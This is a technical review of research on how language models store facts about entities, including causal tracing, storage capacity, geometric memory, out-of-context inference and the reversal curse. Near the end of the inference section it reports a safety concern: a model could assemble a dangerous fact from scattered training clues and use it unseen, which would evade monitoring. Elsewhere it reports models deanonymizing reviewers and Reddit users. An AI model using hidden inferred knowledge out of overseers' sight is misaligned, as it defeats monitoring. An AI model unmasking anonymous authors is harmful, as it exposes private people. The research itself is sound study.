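In the single-biography test, the model saw each invented person's name and employer together in the same document hundreds of times, yet it couldn't answer questions about the employer. So neither co-occurrence nor a plain statement is always enough. In BioCite, by contrast, a model with earlier training learned most facts from one document and its shuffled copies. A clear statement may therefore be enough if the name is close to the fact and the model has already learned to attach facts to names.

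Frequency may also mainly affect how soon a model learns a fact. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), models learned facts about people faster when their biographies were repeated, but after many passes accuracy was about 80% for every group. Large models see many rare documents only a few times, so for them slower learning could leave lasting gaps in knowledge.

The first row of the table is the most direct test of consolidation, and none of these experiments included it. Researchers could insert invented people into the training text of a large model, state each birthplace in the same number of documents, and vary only how many other documents mention the person. With LMEnt's records, they could run a weaker version on real people by comparing facts that have the same number of shared chunks but different numbers of chunks about the subject. Fame could still distort that comparison,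 because well-known people also tend to have clearer and more carefully edited articles.

Even a positive result would show only that other documents help a model recall a fact. To test whether a model can use several documents together, Prato and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers split short stories or books into pieces, scatter the pieces through a large model's training text, and ask the model about the whole plot. The pieces would need to refer to the characters as real documents do, without part numbers in their titles.

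## How a network stores and looks up an entity's properties

Training experiments compare the text a model was trained on with the questions it can answer, but they don't show how the network turns that text into answers. Other researchers have traced single facts through trained networks or worked out how weights could store facts. If training gathers an entity's properties into one store, those properties should come together somewhere in the network.

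### The standard account of a lookup

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that keep a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which is learned during training. Each layer then adds to the vector through attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector in the top layer.

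On the standard account, a model completes "The capital of France is" in three steps:

1. In the early and middle layers, MLPs add information about France to the vector at "France", including properties that the prompt doesn't ask for.
2. Attention passes the relation, "capital of", to the last token, "is".
3. In later layers, attention at "is" draws "Paris" out of the vector at "France".

If a name has several tokens, the information gathers at the last one, the only token that can draw on the whole name.

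The account originated with Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, three times on each of 1,000 factual prompts. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the runs were:

- Clean: the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every vector.
- Corrupted: they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
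- Restored: they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer.

The effect of a vector is the probability it brings back:

effect = P(Seattle, one vector restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

The noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at the last token of the entity's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring an MLP's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, so the researchers looked for the stored facts in the MLPs.

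They then tried to change a fact there. They treated one of an MLP's matrices, W, as a table in which a key vector k for the Space Needle retrieves a value vector v for its properties, so that Wk ≈ v. A small calculated change to W makes the same key return a new value, and the model then gives Paris as the Space Needle's location. On 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This shows that changing one layer can override a fact, but not that the layer stored it originally. Other researchers have changed facts by editing weights outside the places where the method for locating facts finds them.

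*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) worked out the three steps. The researchers switched off parts of GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, testing each on about 1,200 prompts that the intact model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

| Step | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Building up the entity | Cancel early MLPs at the last token of the name (GPT-2) | Words related to the entity fell by about 88% in that token's vector; canceling attention instead cut them by less than 30% |
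| Passing on the relation | Stop the last token from attending to the words outside the name | The answer's probability fell by 35% to 45% |
| Extracting the property | Stop the last token from attending to the name, in middle and upper layers | The answer's probability fell by up to 60% |

The harm from blocking the relation peaked at earlier layers than the harm from blocking the name, which is the evidence for the order of the last two steps. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the model's final answer was the word that attention promoted most in at least one layer. Before that, the entity's vector ranked the answer only about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting it from many other words.

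In these experiments, the vector at the end of the name is the closest thing to a node with its properties attached. But Geva and colleagues counted a word as related if it appeared in Wikipedia passages about the entity, even if it didn't describe the entity. GPT-2's vector for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, gave high scores to "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also to "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The network also builds this vector anew for each prompt, so the presence of several properties in it doesn't show that the weights store them together. And because the prompts were sentences to complete, the results are compatible with Elhelo and colleagues' account, in which the network uses separate parameters for separate question formats.

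Later work has kept the outline but made the steps less distinct. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds that attention matters more in models based on Qwen. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers isolated the relation at the last token and transplanted it into other prompts, which supports the second step.

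*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) traces how single facts get into the entity's vector and finds that different layers can do the same job. This complicates experiments that remove part of the network, because a part may hold a fact even if removing it changes nothing.

### Relations as linear maps

If the vector at "Miles Davis" contains his instrument, his birthplace and much else, the network needs some way to pick out the instrument. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for some relations a simple formula approximates this step:

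o ≈ W_r s + b_r

Here s is the entity's vector in a middle layer, and o is the vector that the model decodes into its answer. The matrix W_r and the vector b_r depend only on the relation r. For "plays the instrument", the same W_r and b_r should map Miles Davis to the trumpet and Carol Jantsch to the tuba.

The researchers calculated W_r and b_r from the model's response to eight examples per relation. They tested 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. In 48% of the relations, the formula gave the same answer as the model for most entities. For companies' chief executives, it matched the model less than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named 69 of them. The formula did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, perhaps because there are too many possible answers for one layer to encode in this way.

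Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the formula to calculate what change to the vector for Miles Davis should make the model answer "guitar", then made the change and checked the answer. For almost all relations, these edits succeeded more often than the formula's predictions did, so the formula describes something the model uses.

They also applied the formula to prompts designed to mislead. After reading twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J usually repeats this. The model ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time on such prompts, but the formula found it in the entity's vector 54% of the time. This fits Calderon and colleagues' view that models often hold facts they fail to state, although here the researchers induced the failure deliberately.

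In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) looked for linear maps in five newer models, with more examples per relation. On Wikipedia facts that the models knew, a map from the entity's vector ranked the correct answer's first token highest 53% to 55% of the time in the three models tested, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the relation's most common answer. These are percentages of facts, so they aren't comparable with the 2023 figure of 48%, which is a percentage of relations. The researchers trained the maps on the answers and didn't edit the models themselves, so the maps may pick up information that the models don't use.

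Software follows every relation in a knowledge graph the same way, whether the link is "chief executive" or "instrument". GPT-J instead seems to have a general rule for some relations and something more complicated for others.

### How much a network can store

A network's storage capacity also limits how it can arrange facts. In a 2024 sequel to their biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li measured this capacity in bits. Specifying one of 200 equally likely birth cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and the five independent properties of each invented person take about 47 bits. Models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, 100 million weights could hold the properties of roughly four million people. The researchers estimated that 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

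The model reaches that rate only if it sees each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, it stores only about 1 bit per weight. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token at the start of every useful text, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

Rounding each weight to 8 bits didn't reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight. A network filled to capacity can therefore store 2 bits of facts in an 8-bit weight, which leaves room for at most four separate copies of each fact, too few for Elhelo and colleagues' six question formats. A model with spare capacity could keep a copy for each format, and these experiments don't show how full commercial models are.

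Newer estimates are somewhat higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 figure of about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-type models and gives an overall range of 2 to 4. It also cites an estimate that memorizing all of Wikidata would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

### Associative and geometric memory

Two networks could store the same facts in the same number of bits but arrange them very differently. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes two possible arrangements. Let Φ(u) be the embedding of entity u, and f(u, v) the score the network gives to v as the entity that follows u.

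In associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary codes, and a separate matrix holds a table of the links between them:

f(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W ≈ Σ Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ, summed over all links (u, v)

The codes for different entities are nearly at right angles, so Φ(u) · Φ(v) ≈ 0, and an entity's code contains no information about its neighbors. Meng and colleagues' key-value table is this kind of memory.

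In geometric memory, the positions of the embeddings hold the facts:

f(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Training arranges the embeddings so that their positions reflect the whole graph, including how close two entities are when no link joins them directly.

A small invented case illustrates the difference. Take "As We May Think" (A), Vannevar Bush (B) and Everett (C), with links A–B and B–C, and ignore what kind of link each one is. The link matrix is:

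| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A lookup table returns exactly these numbers, so it scores the essay and Everett at 0. Now suppose that the network has only one number for each entity and scores a pair by multiplying their numbers. The best fit, called a rank-one factorization, gives 0.59 to A, 0.84 to B and 0.59 to C. The scores become:

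| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| **B** | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| **C** | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The real links score 0.50. The essay and Everett score about 0.35, even though no document links them, because the compression has connected them through Bush.

It has also given Bush his highest score with himself. Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that networks usually suppress such self-links. Here, giving each entity a second number and subtracting the products of those numbers from the scores would restore the original matrix exactly. The essay's score with Everett would return to 0, but the two would still have identical positions, so a later part of the network could detect that they are related.

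It is unclear why training should produce a geometry. In very small graphs, a network with frozen embeddings and a wide middle layer learned the lookup table in two training steps, while a geometry took about 100. A geometry also doesn't save space in simple graphs with about as many links as entities. The outcome also depends on the training settings. With larger random starting values and a low learning rate, a small network stored a ring of 15 entities purely as a lookup table.

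### The path-star experiment

The main evidence for geometric memory comes from a task that should be very hard for a lookup table. A path-star graph has thousands of separate paths leading out from a central node. Given the node at the end of a path, the model must write out the path from the center. The hardest part is choosing the first node after the center, because the model must know which of the thousands of paths ends at the given node. A model using a lookup table would have to follow the links back one at a time without writing anything down.

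Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on three large graphs, with 5,000 paths of length 5, 10,000 of length 6 and 10,000 of length 10. The training data contained every link as a pair of nodes, plus complete paths for 75% of the end nodes. On the remaining paths, which the models had seen only as separate links, accuracy was as high as 100%. A random guess at the first node would be right once in 5,000 or 10,000 tries, depending on the graph. Models also learned to choose the first node when trained on that choice alone.

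In the embeddings, the end of a path lay closer to the first node of its own path than to the first nodes of other paths, so the model may have solved the task by choosing the nearest one. This pattern appeared even in models that had trained only on single links. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, the model failed the task even after 50,000 passes through the data. They call this preliminary evidence that lookup tables can't learn such long chains.

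For the large graphs, the training data also had to include reverse links, giving each pair in both orders. Models that saw only outward links failed to find paths in either direction. With only inward links, they could trace some paths back to the center but couldn't write them outward. In very small graphs, links in one direction were enough for a geometry to form. Ordinary text often states a fact in only one order, so the need for reverse links could matter a great deal for models trained on it.

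Noroozizadeh and colleagues stress that their evidence for this kind of reasoning comes only from small to mid-sized networks on symbolic tasks, where each node is a single token and there is only one kind of link. Real text is much less orderly, with varied names and phrasings.

Even for symbolic graphs, the results are mixed. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained small transformers to memorize 60-node graphs almost perfectly, then compared distances in the graph with distances between the network's vectors. The correlation was about 0.04, effectively zero, for chains and rings. It was 0.33 for random graphs in which every node had three links, and 0.63 for "small-world" graphs, which combine local clusters with a few long-range links.

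Their explanation is that a geometry forms only if the graph is irregular enough that its nodes aren't interchangeable. The difference in method may also matter. Reddy and colleagues report distances at the network's final layer, whereas Noroozizadeh and colleagues mostly examined the embeddings. They found that some networks place linked nodes far apart and nodes two links apart close together. A test of whether linked nodes are close together would miss that arrangement. A real knowledge graph is more like the irregular small-world graphs than like a ring, so the negative results may not apply to it.

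### Scattered facts and false associations

On the associative account, each document adds its own entries to the table. A document about Bush's war work doesn't change the entry for his birthplace. Getting from the essay to Everett takes two lookups, first from the essay to Bush and then from Bush to Everett. Errors should mostly be missing facts or mix-ups between codes that happen to overlap.

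On the geometric account, training on any document about Bush changes the same vector. Facts from separate documents can therefore affect one another, and the network can relate entities that no document mentions together. But the essay's link to Everett helps only with questions about where its author came from, and a model with the same geometry might also wrongly state that Bush wrote the essay in Everett. Because the facts share a vector, correcting one could disturb others.

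The path-star graph has only one kind of link, so it can't show how a network would keep Bush's birthplace apart from his office. Ravfogel and colleagues' theory covers several relations. In it, an entity's embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each of its properties:

Φ(Bush) ≈ birthplace(Everett) + office(director) + …

The MLP only selects the term that answers the question and doesn't store the facts. This would be a strong form of consolidation, because each new fact about an entity becomes part of the same vector.

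Ravfogel and colleagues tested the theory by training one-layer transformers on 4,096 invented entities with up to 16 random properties each. Trained embeddings of 128 numbers were enough to memorize everything, while frozen random embeddings needed 512 for the largest set. In the strongest test, the team froze the trained network, invented a new set of facts and calculated embeddings that encoded them. The MLP answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so it can't have been a table of the old facts.

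When the vectors were too short to hold all the facts, 78% to 84% of the errors gave a different property of the right entity, as if the model had been asked for Bush's birthplace and given his employer. Random errors would do this less than 1% of the time. Among networks with similar accuracy, the share was 84% with trained embeddings and 39% with frozen ones, so the errors help distinguish the two kinds of memory.

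Real people share surnames, so the embedding of "Bush" can't hold one man's record, and the network would have to assemble the sum in later layers, as the standard account of lookup suggests. GPT-2's association of Sukarno with Bangkok looks like an error that a geometry would produce, but it could also come from names often appearing in the same articles. Ravfogel and colleagues see a similar resemblance when a model confuses one capital city with another, and leave it to future work to test whether such errors in large models have the same cause.

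## Whether models infer properties that no document states

If every document about Vannevar Bush changes the same vector, a model might store facts about him that none of them states, such as that he spoke English. A model with only separate associations would have to combine them to infer such a fact when asked.

This ability is called inductive out-of-context reasoning. "Out-of-context" means that the evidence appears in training but not in the prompt, and "inductive" means that the model has to draw one conclusion from many examples. Most of the research showing this ability comes from fine-tuning models on artificial puzzles. Tests of what models infer about real people are newer and harder to interpret.

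### The city task

In the founding experiment, *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gave codes such as "City 50337" to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos.

1. They wrote 5,045 short texts about each coded city, each giving its distance or compass direction from another city. One text puts City 50337, which is Paris, 11,800 km from Santiago.
2. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no close neighbor would give the answer away. They also added random errors of up to 200 km, so that the model couldn't match a distance it had memorized.
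3. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a single pass through the texts. A standing instruction explained that a GPS company uses codes for real cities.
4. They asked the model which city the code stood for, what country it was in and what people ate there. The prompt contained no distances, and the model couldn't reason in writing first.

A single distance only places City 50337 on a circle around the other city. London and Paris are both about 11,650 km from Santiago, so the Santiago text can't separate them. Kinshasa is about 6,050 km from Paris and 6,380 km from London, but with errors of up to 200 km, a stated distance of 6,200 km would fit either. Over hundreds of cities the errors largely cancel out, and only places very near Paris keep the total mismatch small:

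mismatch(x) = Σ (distance from x to city i − stated distance i)², summed over all the distance texts

The model doesn't have to calculate this. Training rewards accurate predictions of distance, and treating City 50337 as Paris is an easy way to make them, because the model has already learned roughly how far Paris is from other places.

GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs with different codes. It gave the correct local food a probability of 57% when the four wrong options came from neighboring countries. GPT-4 did much better on the questions about the cities, and its average distance error was about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5.

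A model that tended to answer "Paris" whatever the code would be right about one of the five codes. To allow for this, Treutlein and colleagues used as a baseline how often the model gave the same answer when asked about the other codes. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was the model's score before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 consistently beat both baselines.

An ordinary GPT-3.5 was also tested with up to 200 of the training texts in its prompt, again without written reasoning. It did no better than the baseline, and going from 10 texts to 200 hardly helped. GPT-4o did better, but still not as well as the fine-tuned models. So the fine-tuned models had probably identified the city during training, rather than recalling a batch of distances when asked and working it out then.

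### Coins, functions and parity

The other four tasks hide different kinds of information.

| Task | Each training text | What the model must infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | The coin's bias | Low accuracy, but better than the baseline on the direction of the bias |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a random name | The rule, such as x + 14 | GPT-3.5 could write out most of the simple rules but struggled with more complex ones |
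| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions are in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the right value a probability of 80% on average |

The coin experiment is the clearest case of pooling weak evidence. A single head raises the odds of a 0.8 bias over a 0.7 bias by a factor of only about 1.14, and even an ideal observer needs at least 122 flips to tell the two apart nine times in ten. When asked to choose, every model preferred 0.8, but those trained on a 0.8 coin preferred it more strongly. The researchers could tell from the strength of that preference which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The result is notable because some of what the models learned carried over to questions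 in words, whereas any network trained on coin flips will learn to predict heads at about the right rate.

Performance was poor on the mixture task, in which no name connects the examples. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that names such as "City 50337" may help a model store what it infers, which would fit the earlier evidence that models attach facts to names. But the task is also harder in other ways, so the poor score isn't enough to show that names help.

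### Recognizing a chatbot from its replies

A related ability is abduction, inferring the most likely explanation for an observation, such as rain for a wet lawn. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model could use descriptions from its training to identify the source of a piece of text.

Researchers invented three chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, with no examples of its replies. Then they put sample replies into the conversation as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

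GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, but it already did so 49% of the time with no sample replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots, and replies full of vowels made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini failed on all three. One success in six, on the chatbot that GPT-4o already favored, is weak evidence for a general ability.

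In a second experiment, the researchers also used the samples for training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words that began with vowels. A model that had first learned the descriptions took four rounds to use such words half the time, compared with seven for a model that hadn't learned them, so the stored description affected later learning. But the model called itself Axolotl most often after the second round, then less and less often, with one brief exception. Imran and colleagues can't say whether it had forgotten the name or had never relied on the inference.

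### A new name for something already known

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied the internal workings of a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, on the city and function tasks. They fine-tuned it by training small add-on matrices while keeping the original weights unchanged. When they put an add-on in just one layer, it added nearly the same vector to the network's activations whatever the text. They then replaced the add-on with a single trained vector, inserted wherever the code name appeared, and the model did as well or better.

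The proposed explanation is that the model already has an internal representation of Tokyo, which later layers use to answer questions about food, language and so on. Fine-tuning only has to find a vector that steers the code toward that representation. However, the trained vectors barely resembled the obvious candidate, which is the difference between the network's activity at the real name and at the code. Separate training runs also produced different vectors.

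In the same replication, Gemma scored close to zero on questions about the hidden city and function when it had add-ons in every layer. Wang and colleagues think the extra add-ons let the model overfit to the training texts. Ordinary training adjusts the whole network, so it also leaves plenty of room for a model to predict the text without inferring anything.

If this explanation is right, the city task shows that a model can link a new name to an entity it has already learned well, but not that it can build up a new entity from clues. An appendix to *Connecting the Dots* supports this. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 models identified it as Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city, which is the closer comparison to a little-known person.

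Inference also depends on how the model represents what it already knows. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) opens with the example of Mary, an invented person who grew up in France, attended French schools and writes in French. No text states her native language, but a model should assume it is French.

To test whether models infer properties that no document states, researchers assigned each continent a random animal and fine-tuned models on sentences from an imaginary novel in which Italy's emblem shows a crab. The sentences never mentioned continents. A model that uses what it already knows should give Munich a crab too, because Munich and Italy are both in Europe. The researchers repeated this with 70 relations in 11 models.

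The best predictor of success was how well a linear probe could read the original property, here the continent, from the network's activity at the entity's name. Within each model, the correlation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92, and between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for four other factors, including how well the model could recall the property. So a model can state a fact reliably and still be unable to use it to infer something else. However, each inference in this test needs only one stored property, while the conclusion about Mary rests on several weaker clues.

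### Aliases and profiles of real people

The puzzles mostly avoid two problems that arise with real people: the model has to work out which names belong together, and it often has few clues.

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) argues that pretrained models should be able to match two names with few letters in common, because their training text uses both for the same entity. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) provides some support. In five models, the internal representations of mentions of the same entity tended to cluster together, apart from those of other entities, with scores of 0.66 to 0.9 on measures similar to precision and recall. But articles often state that a person has two names, so the clusters don't show that the models inferred any of the links. No study seems to have directly tested whether models infer such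 links for real people.

The evidence on profiles is better. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a piece of writing without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 confidential reviews from the 2020 ICML machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public, so the model must have relied on what it had learned from other writing by or about these people.

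Some of that is knowledge of who works on what. On 34 recent papers, Claude Opus 5.5 could name an author 12% of the time from five keywords and 53% from the title and abstract, but 76% from the full text. Some reviewers also reveal who they are by citing their own work. Among published journal reviews, Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of those with such citations and 17% of the rest.

Reddit users are closer to the case of an obscure person with scattered traces, because a user's comments are spread over many pages and few pages describe how that user writes. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of new comments. It was right for 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, and for 2% of comments by users with none.

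This result may reflect a profile built from many documents, but a model could also produce it by storing hundreds of separate comments with their usernames and matching a new comment to the most similar one. Desai and colleagues also ran a test in the other direction. They gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, had it imitate the user, and then asked it who had written the result. It named the user 45% of the time for accounts that it had both rated as familiar and identified from real comments, and never for accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor identified. So a username and forum are enough for the model to recall something distinctive about the writer, though this could still be the memory of a few comments.

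The models could also reason before answering, so they may have combined some of the facts then. More reasoning raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 8% to 38% for accounts it rated a little familiar, but made almost no difference for very familiar ones, which it already named 88% of the time at low effort. For the best-known users, most of the combining seems to have happened in training. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) also links anonymous accounts to people, but its system can search the web and compare supplied profiles, so its success is little evidence of what the weights contain.

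For people with few traces online, apparent knowledge may be guesswork. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested GPT-4o on 303 EU residents. The model was at least 60% accurate on 11 of 50 features, including gender, hair color and languages spoken. A name often reveals a person's gender and likely language. The researchers note that the model also predicted blue eyes correctly, although brown is the most common eye color worldwide. But the model could have guessed this too, since blue eyes are common in much of Europe.

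An earlier method corrects for such cues. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, measures how much a person's name raises the log-probability of a true fact, compared with the words "This person", and subtracts a share of the same boost from similar names:

score = boost(name) − α × average boost(similar names)

Here α sets how much to subtract. Across 200 people and 15 models, the models had memorized more about people with a larger web presence, and larger models had memorized more. The facts came from Wikidata, so the scores measure recall of stated facts more than inference.

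### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The puzzles are much easier than making inferences from real training text. Thousands of texts, all on one subject, refer to each coded city by one unique name. The instruction states that the name stands for a real city, and the fine-tuning data contains no distracting material. Real training text may mention a minor historical figure only a few times, in scattered places and under more than one name. Treutlein and colleagues accept that irrelevant documents could make the inference harder in pretraining, but suggest that more varied text could help.

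The Reddit results suggest that pretraining can connect hundreds of traces to one name, but offer little sign that it does so from a handful. Researchers could find out how many are enough by varying the number of indirect clues about invented people in a large pretraining run.

Treutlein and colleagues raised the question because of a safety concern. A developer might delete every explicit statement of a dangerous fact, such as one about making a pathogen, from the training data and still leave clues in ordinary laboratory protocols. A model that pieced these together could use the fact without writing it down, which people would find hard to monitor. In 2024 they thought models were unlikely to manage this in dangerous fields, where the inferences are far more complex than locating a city. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests the ability may grow with scale, although the two models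 may differ in more than size.

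## Whether a fact can be recalled from either entity

The simplest inference from a stored fact about two entities is the same fact stated starting from the other entity. A knowledge graph provides this automatically, but models trained to predict the next token often fail at it, which researchers call the reversal curse.

### The original experiments

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, paired invented names with invented descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts always written with the name first and 30 always written with the description first, using 30 wordings of each fact. They then tested whether the model could recall every fact from the name and from the description, using new wordings.

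| Order in training | Question in the same order | Reverse question |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A score of zero could mean that the model had learned the reverse link too weakly to state it. The team therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random one. They found no significant difference in 12 fine-tuning runs across four model sizes. Adding other facts to the training data in both orders, as examples of reversal, didn't help. Yet models could reverse a fact when the prompt contained it.

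They also tested GPT-4 on the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. Given the parent's name and ten attempts, it named the child in only 33% of those pairs. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but didn't name Tom Cruise as her son. This test is less controlled, because the researchers didn't know how often each order appeared in training, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid answering questions about private people. Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

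### Why next-token training favors one direction

Suppose a document contains "Vannevar Bush directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development", and no other document links the two.

1. When the model reaches the office's name, the loss includes −log P(office | Bush directed). Training makes the office more likely after Bush.
2. When the model predicted Bush's name, the office hadn't appeared yet. The loss there includes only −log P(Bush | earlier text).
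3. "Who directed the Office of Scientific Research and Development?" depends on P(Bush | office). The document never rewards the model for raising that probability.

Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, work this out for a one-layer network. Let Y[B, A] be the support that seeing A gives to predicting B. Training on the two-token text "A B" changes the table as follows:

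- Y[B, A] rises in proportion to 1 − P(B | A).
- Y[A, B] doesn't change, because B was never part of the context for a prediction.

The probability of B after A approaches 1, while the probability of A after B stays at chance. Because a deep network shares its weights among many facts, an update could in principle affect both directions. Berglund and colleagues suggest that it doesn't because each update is "myopic", improving the current prediction whether or not that helps with later questions.

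A reversed sentence expresses the same fact only if the relation has a proper inverse. "Bush directed the office" becomes "the office's director was Bush", but swapping only the names gives nonsense. Some inverses also have many answers. Many people were born in Everett, so a model asked to name one hasn't failed if it doesn't name Bush. The invented descriptions avoid this problem because each fits only one person.

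### Word order or the meaning of relations

A model might fail on reverse questions because it hasn't learned that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this cause from the effect of word order. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about small invented graphs, each with three people, their jobs and two relationships. In one graph, Edward Dane Burke is the husband of Gabriel Bode Arnold, who is a friend of Michael Brett Ferguson.

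The training graphs stated every relationship from both sides. The text for 500 test graphs stated only one side, such as "Edward is the husband of Gabriel". This allows two kinds of question:

- "Who is the wife of Edward?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the names in their original order. Accuracy on such questions peaked above 95%.
- "Who is the husband of Gabriel?" uses the stated relation but reverses the order of the names. Accuracy peaked at around 50%.

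Symmetric relations such as friendship, which have no separate inverse to learn, showed a similar drop when the order changed. This is good evidence that word order causes most of the failure.

The 95% score is weaker evidence that the models understood inverses. Edward comes first in only one relationship, so a model could answer "Gabriel" without using the meaning of "wife". After training on 2,000 graphs, models with high scores on these questions still scored near zero when a prompt stated a relationship between new people and asked for its inverse. With 10,000 graphs, they completed 95% of such prompts correctly, so they can learn the rule from enough examples.

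The 50% score is also well above the zero that Berglund and colleagues reported. One possible reason is that Zhu and colleagues shuffled the sentences in each paragraph. Gabriel's name could therefore come before Edward's, which gave the model some training in predicting Edward after Gabriel.

For jobs, the training text used both orders, as in "chef is the job of A" and "A works as a chef". Accuracy peaked above 95% and hardly differed between two forms of question, which the researchers take as evidence that seeing both orders removes the gap. But both forms give the person and ask for the job, so they don't test whether the model can recall a person from a job.

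### Training objectives that repair reversal

If the loss never rewards predicting the first entity from the second, one remedy is to change it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept next-token prediction but trained on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within each entity's name in their original order.

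In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what such remedies change inside the network by comparing two training objectives. One hides words and has the model fill them in using the text on both sides. The other keeps next-token prediction but puts a copy of each sentence, with blanks, before the original, as in "___ directed the office. Bush directed the office." The model has therefore already seen the office when it predicts "Bush".

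The training data included most facts in both directions but the test facts in only one. The table gives accuracy on reverse questions about the test facts.

| Data | Filling in hidden words | Next-token training with blanked copies | Either objective, first entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

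Ordinary next-token training scored near zero. The last column is the most informative because the model was trained on the same facts and filled in other missing words, but it was never trained to predict the first entity and couldn't answer any reverse questions.

The researchers then compared the network's internal activity just before it answered a forward question and the matching reverse question. If both questions used one shared fact, the two patterns should have been closer to each other than to the patterns for unrelated facts, but they were far apart. A linear probe also failed to find a consistent change in activity from a fact to its reverse. In the next-token model, that change resembled the change between any two unrelated facts. In the fill-in model, it resembled the change between two facts about the same entity.

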